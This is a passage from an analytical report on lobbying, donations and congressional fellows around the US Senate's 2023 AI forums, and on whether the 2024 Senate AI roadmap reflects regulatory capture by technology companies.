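Campaign donors can meet senators at fundraising events. In July 2022, for instance, Bloomberg reported that Schumer had told donors a technology antitrust bill was unlikely to pass. Campaigns have to disclose the names and employers of people who give more than $200, so researchers can estimate how much comes from each industry.

The shadow report says that Schumer took more than $780,000 from the technology sector, more than almost any other member of Congress. It attributes the figure to Fight for the Future and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, but does not say which years the figure covers or how the groups defined the sector. It also calls the contributions a "significant proportion" of the four companies' $64 million, which is wrong because lobbying budgets and campaign contributions are separate. Companies may not give their own funds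 to a federal candidate's campaign, so the money must come from individuals and political action committees. The contributions also equal only about 1% of $64 million.

Former staff offer a different kind of access, since they know how an office works and whom to call. Lobbyists must disclose recent government jobs when they register, but a former aide who joins a company in another role does not appear in the register. The shadow report's figure of more than 80 former Schumer staffers comes from a New York Post investigation published in May 2022, sixteen months before the first forum. The investigation describes them as "working directly with" companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Apple, which could include outside consultants as well as employees. Schumer had been in Congress since 1981, so the total may include people who left his office long ago. A later example is Ryan McConaghy,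 a former senior adviser to Schumer and now a partner at Forbes Tate, which Bloomberg Government ranks among the top 20 firms for AI lobbying revenue in 2025.

In July 2022, more than a year before the forums, advocacy groups asked Schumer to recuse himself from legislation on the largest technology companies. Two antitrust bills were then waiting for a vote in the full Senate. One would have opened app stores to more competition, and the other would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and did not bring either to a vote. The shadow report says the recusal request was "to no avail" and records no reply from Schumer's office.

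Schumer repeatedly said he had not held the votes because he was not confident that the bills had enough support, according to Demand Progress (2025), a letter to Schumer from a progressive advocacy group and twelve other organisations. The letter calls this implausible because the bills had cleared the Judiciary Committee by 20 votes to 2 and 16 to 6, and senators as far apart as Warren and Hawley said they had enough votes. It also notes that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The committee votes are the better evidence, since the 2025 vote came three years later and concerned a different question. None of these votes shows whether donations or former staff influenced Schumer's decision.

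### Fellows in senators' offices

Outside donors can also pay people who work in Congress. According to a Politico investigation that Lazzaro summarised in October 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow who was funded by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, and worked on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

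A fellow may have more access than a lobbyist, because the fellow works for the senator and can help draft legislation or choose witnesses. But fellows do not appear in lobbying reports, and the public record of their funding consists largely of grants. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists $2,869,940 for that year's group of technology policy fellows, but reporters had to connect its money with particular Senate offices.

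Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". The conflict of interest is a fair concern, but the description is too simple. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, although Lazzaro notes its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its backing from Silicon Valley billionaires. It wanted Washington to pay more attention to AI's long-term dangers, and critics feared this would distract Congress from immediate rules on technology companies.

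The forum agenda gives that fear little support, since only the eighth of the nine meetings was mainly about extreme risks. Blumenthal, whose fellow came from OpenAI, was also backing an oversight board for AI developers, though such rules can keep out competitors. Lazzaro identifies no forum invitation or legislation that a fellow shaped.

Another programme placed scientists in some of the same offices. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six AI fellows who came to Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, including one each for Heinrich and Rounds. The six had previously worked in universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Akin, a law firm, does not say who paid for the fellowships. Senators who lacked technical staff had good reason to want the fellows, but some of the advice on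 how to judge the companies came from the companies' former employees.

### How 2023 compares with later years

Lobbying on AI has grown since the forums. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 individual AI lobbyists in 2025, 62% more than in 2023 by the same method. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 17%. Business still hired 82% of them, counting each lobbyist once per client.

According to Bloomberg Government, outside lobbying firms received nearly $300 million from 2023 through 2025 from clients they represented on AI. Almost $130 million of that came in 2025, and about $170 million in 2023 and 2024 combined. These figures exclude companies' own lobbying departments and, like the totals for 2023, may include fees for other issues.

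*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million in AI lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government had called $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 a record, so the two sets of figures are probably not directly comparable.

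Some of the growth in lobbying has come from groups other than AI developers. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more in 2025 than Apple or Anthropic did, as the copyright dispute from the seventh forum continued. Election spending has been far larger. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) told a House committee on behalf of Public Citizen that large technology companies and their leaders spent more than $764.5 million on politics in 2024 and 2025. Elon Musk, a guest at the first forum, accounted for about $350 million of that, or 46%.

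## Whether the roadmap shows regulatory capture

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts published the Senate AI roadmap, 31 pages of recommendations addressed mainly to Senate committees. Many critics saw it as the work of industry. Some accusations of capture in AI policy are that companies weakened or delayed rules that would have protected the public. Others are that the largest companies wanted rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply with them. The two kinds of capture would produce very different documents, and the roadmap looks much more like the result of weakening and delay.

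### What would count as capture

*Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the research by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, gives a broad and a narrow definition of capture, which Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Neither definition settles whether the roadmap shows capture. The broad one is so inclusive that it would count even a union that wins a retraining programme as having captured the Senate, and the narrow one doesn't apply because the United States had no AI regulator.

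Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a more practical definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This excludes cases where a company persuades senators to adopt a good policy, or where senators would have adopted a bad one anyway.

The team interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, between the last forum and the roadmap. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way industry influenced policy. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, but most also thought US policy did not yet reflect capture. The paper cautions against alleging capture while the debate continues.

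Regulatory capture is hard to prove even in well-studied cases. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach reviews a 2014 book whose editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, require evidence that industry deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. They concede that probably no known case meets this test without controversy. They accept that capture can consist of too little regulation, which they call "corrosive capture". Wallach objects to a chapter that infers capture from industry getting its way, since the companies may have won the argument. The same objection applies to any claim that the roadmap shows capture.

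### Rules that keep rivals out

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, explains why a large technology company might ask for regulation. Legislators who know little about a technology turn for advice to the companies that build it. Those companies can propose standards that match what they already do, and smaller competitors must then bear the cost of meeting them. Dickinson recommends passing fewer technology laws and relying on general ones, so this theory also suits people who oppose regulation for other reasons. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who allege regulatory capture, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

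A partner in that firm, Martin Casado, took part in the eighth forum, on the risks of AI. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he warned that predictions of doom could cause panic and lead to "misguided regulations". Miller reported that the participants quickly dismissed the suspicion that such alarm was a bid for regulatory capture.

Their rejection of the theory is weak evidence against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had representatives present, and Miller's account does not give the arguments that persuaded the participants. It also describes the theory both as a claim that companies like OpenAI wanted to keep others out of the business and as a claim that regulation could stifle innovation. Participants could easily have rejected one of these claims and accepted the other.

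Stuart Russell's remark about the same forum suggests that industry influence would weaken regulation. If the people who put the risk of catastrophe at zero were mostly those with a financial interest in AI, then the participants with the most money at stake mostly favoured playing the danger down. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out rivals would have played it up. Russell found it "a bit disappointing how much people's interests dictate their beliefs", but the causation could run the other way, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. His account is also only one person's recollection, and another participant told Axios that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to answer.

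The roadmap offers little to a company that wants to keep competitors out. It proposes no licence for AI developers and no new regulator. It recommends that committees address the difficulties start-ups face and work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, praised it for not calling for a single federal AI agency. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects about twenty statements, including his.

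Large companies could still benefit from the roadmap's omissions. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, noted that the roadmap never mentions the concentration of the AI market. But her complaint is about missing competition rules, so it belongs with the accusation that industry weakened regulation.

### What industry wanted, and what others wanted

The accusation that industry weakened or delayed regulation rests on four premises: industry had greater access than other groups, it wanted something different from them, the roadmap matched its wishes, and a more balanced process would have produced a different result. The first premise holds. Companies were the largest group at the forums, although they had only 38% of the places, and businesses hired most of the lobbyists. Schumer had also met Elon Musk to discuss AI regulation in April 2023, two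 months before announcing the forums, according to the shadow report from Friends of the Earth and its allies.

Industry wanted something different on only some subjects. On research funding, the hosts reported complete agreement at the second forum. On privacy, most participants in the sixth forum thought that any AI law should include privacy rules, though they disagreed about the details. Todd Young said in November 2023 that he had expected more disagreement over the role of government. Companies did not oppose every mandate. Microsoft, for example, endorsed a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates.

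The main division was over binding duties for companies that build or use AI. Bonnie Castillo, the head of National Nurses United, wanted to require employers to show that a system was safe before using it on patients. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted a law against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate model that people could understand was available. Zachary Lipton of Abridge, a health-care AI company, preferred narrower policies for particular applications. But some resistance to new rules came from outside industry. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that existing laws already covered many of the harms.

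### How the roadmap answered the requests

The table compares some of the participants' requests, taken from their written statements or from accounts of the forums, with the text of the roadmap.

| Request | Who made it | What the roadmap contains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for AI research | Industry, and all attendees of the second forum according to the hosts | A target of at least $32 billion a year |
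| More spending on defence AI | Most industry representatives at the ninth forum | Support for more funding, with a list of projects but no total |
| A comprehensive privacy law | Public Knowledge, Mozilla and others | Support for a "strong" law, with a list of subjects it should cover |
| Tests of AI tools before and after deployment | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Committees should consider case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, "if necessary" |
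| A legal right for nurses to bargain over AI at work | National Nurses United | Encouragement to consult unions, but no new bargaining right |
| A federal right to one's voice and likeness | SAG-AFTRA | Committees should consider whether a law is needed |
| An end to broad exemptions for security agencies | ACLU and Brennan Center | No recommendation |

The $32 billion figure comes from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission recommended spending $8 billion on non-defence work in the 2024 financial year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that all attendees of the second forum supported spending at least this much. Those attendees included the leaders of the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as well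 as Marc Andreessen and other investors.

The funding figure was more than two years old and civil society also backed it, so companies did not need the forums to overcome opposition to it. But industry could still have influenced the figure earlier, since a former chief executive of Google had led the commission that proposed it.

Much of the money would go to public research. The priorities include the National Science Foundation, the national laboratories, a shared computing resource for researchers and the government's AI Safety Institute. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, feared the spending would still strengthen the companies that supply AI infrastructure, and wanted assurances that it would not. Schumer said a similar amount could go to defence, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially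 a dangerous detour, critics say*.

On regulation, the roadmap mostly "encourages" committees to "consider" or "explore" a question. The hosts had no power to order committees to act, and they also used "encourages" about the $32 billion. But they could be specific, and they named six pending bills by number, on subjects including research prizes, small-business loans and data on automation. As the roadmap describes them, none of the six would impose a duty on AI developers. The hosts did not name the main bills on election deepfakes or digital replicas, although participants had discussed both subjects at length.

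The clearest example of weakening is the roadmap's treatment of bias. The hosts wrote in their summary of the fourth forum that a number of participants had described the effects of AI in areas such as housing and criminal justice as "happening now". The recommendations say only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". They ask committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix, which is correct if "biased" is included. The roadmap does insist that existing civil rights law must apply to AI, and it suggests that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires an explanation.

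Privacy is the main exception to the pattern. The hosts supported a comprehensive federal privacy law outright and said it should address limits on data collection and rules for data brokers, among other subjects. Civil society wanted such a law, but the Software Alliance, a trade group, also welcomed the recommendation, and some participants in the sixth forum had argued that a national standard would give AI developers legal certainty. The recommendation therefore does not show that the hosts defied industry. The roadmap does not say whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, a question on which companies and privacy advocates often disagree.

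### How people received it

Industry welcomed the roadmap. Arvind Krishna of IBM, a guest at the first forum, commended it and promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the second, found the praise revealing because it came from groups that had opposed any governance of AI. The praise is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that companies caused the result that suited them.

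After the second forum, Venkatasubramanian approved of how many participants, even from business, talked about the need for "rules of the road". By May he considered the whole process "skewed and overbalanced", and he said the roadmap paid "superficial lip service" to civil rights and accountability. Alondra Nelson, who also attended that forum, had led the drafting of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She welcomed the search for bipartisan agreement but said that compromise had stripped the roadmap of protections for rights and liberties. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee, who had spoken at the elections forum, compared it to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement".

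In the statement that Miller and Hendrix published, Maya Wiley called the roadmap "a first small step" and approved of its passages on privacy and on consulting workers, but objected that the emphasis on innovation overshadowed real harms. She was harsher in an email to Roll Call, saying that the roadmap focused "almost solely on the type of investment needed to bolster Big Tech". Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a guest at the sixth forum, was more positive. He thought the process had educated senators, though he regretted the lack of a specialist regulator and of stronger measures on competition. Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" between supporting innovation and reducing risk.

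Evan Greer of Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Sam Altman and technology lobbyists had written it. She complained that companies including Amazon had received far more airtime than human rights groups, but nobody from Amazon is on the official list of participants.

Kak and Myers West made the strongest complaint about delay, arguing that the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. The shadow report, to which AI Now contributed, develops the argument with a timeline. While the Senate held discussions, the European Union passed its AI Act, President Biden issued an executive order and the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI. Schumer said in May 2023 that there was "no time for waste or delay", but a year later he had brought no AI bill to the floor.

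The coalition refused to analyse the roadmap in depth, calling it futile to engage with the product of such a process. Instead it gathered 206 sources to show that Congress already had enough evidence to legislate in eleven areas, from racial justice and labour to climate change. It said the Senate's discussion had entirely left out several subjects, including AI's environmental impact. That is slightly unfair, because the roadmap asks for better data on data centres' energy use and for ways to limit their rising demand. But it treats energy as a matter of cost and competition with China, and does not mention climate change.

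The forums clearly took time. In November 2023 Schumer promised legislation within months, but by December he was calling a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious", as Fortune (2023) reported. It is harder to show that the forums stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Committees kept working throughout, and on the day the roadmap came out, the Rules Committee sent three bills on AI in elections to the full Senate.

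### Whether a more balanced process would have changed the result

The claim that company participants weakened the roadmap's recommendations is the weakest part of the case for regulatory capture, because nobody can rerun the forums with different guests. However, some forums had fewer company participants than others, which allows a rough check. If the claim is right, the subjects discussed at those forums should have produced firmer recommendations.

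The sixth forum offers mixed evidence that having fewer companies in the room led to stronger rules. It had the smallest share of company participants, and its main subject, privacy, received the roadmap's firmest support for regulation. But the same people discussed liability in the same session, and on liability the roadmap only asks committees to consider whether new standards are necessary. Unions outnumbered companies at the workforce forum and got consultation and retraining. Companies had just over a quarter of the places at the elections forum, where the hosts mainly encouraged voluntary action. Nine forums on different subjects cannot settle whether the balance of participants shaped the roadmap, and lobbyists could reach senators in other ways. Still, there is little evidence here that a more balanced guest list alone would have produced stronger rules.

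Compromise between the parties explains much of the roadmap. The hosts set out to identify areas of consensus, so either party's pair of senators could keep a proposal out. Rounds did not need a company to persuade him that regulation was risky. In December he said that European rules would "chase AI development to the United States" and that he did not want American rules to chase it to the country's adversaries. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Schumer's side had 51. A chapter in the book that Wallach reviews describes a similar case, in which the agency that oversaw offshore drilling favored production in line with a broad public consensus, though critics said that oil companies had captured it.

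Deference to the committees cannot explain why the hosts were precise about spending and vague about most regulation. Schumer said that the group's work was meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, which could explain cautious wording on its own. But the appropriations committee has just as much authority over money, and the hosts still gave a spending figure.

Rumman Chowdhury, who attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to advance specific legislation because it was an election year and voters cared mainly about inflation and the economy. She also said that most senators were about to face re-election, but only about a third of Senate seats come up every two years. An approaching election leaves less time for difficult bills, but it would not have stopped the hosts from recommending stronger ones.

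*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Abeba Birhane had also signed the shadow report. The study makes it more plausible that companies tried to influence the Senate, but it cannot show what the roadmap would have contained without the companies' involvement.

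### What Congress has enacted since

Congress has acted on one of the roadmap's narrower suggestions. The hosts supported considering legislation against distributing intimate images without consent, and the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, even when they are AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has also put AI provisions into its annual defence acts, as Rounds had said it would need to do every year.

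As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law regulating AI developers. The three election bills that the Rules Committee approved in May 2024 expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, as did the bill to authorise the shared computing resource for researchers. Congress never provided the $32 billion in annual funding. Deadlock therefore blocked both industry's largest request and the rules that civil society wanted. The outcome still suited companies better, because they could raise private money for research and remained free of general federal rules on AI.
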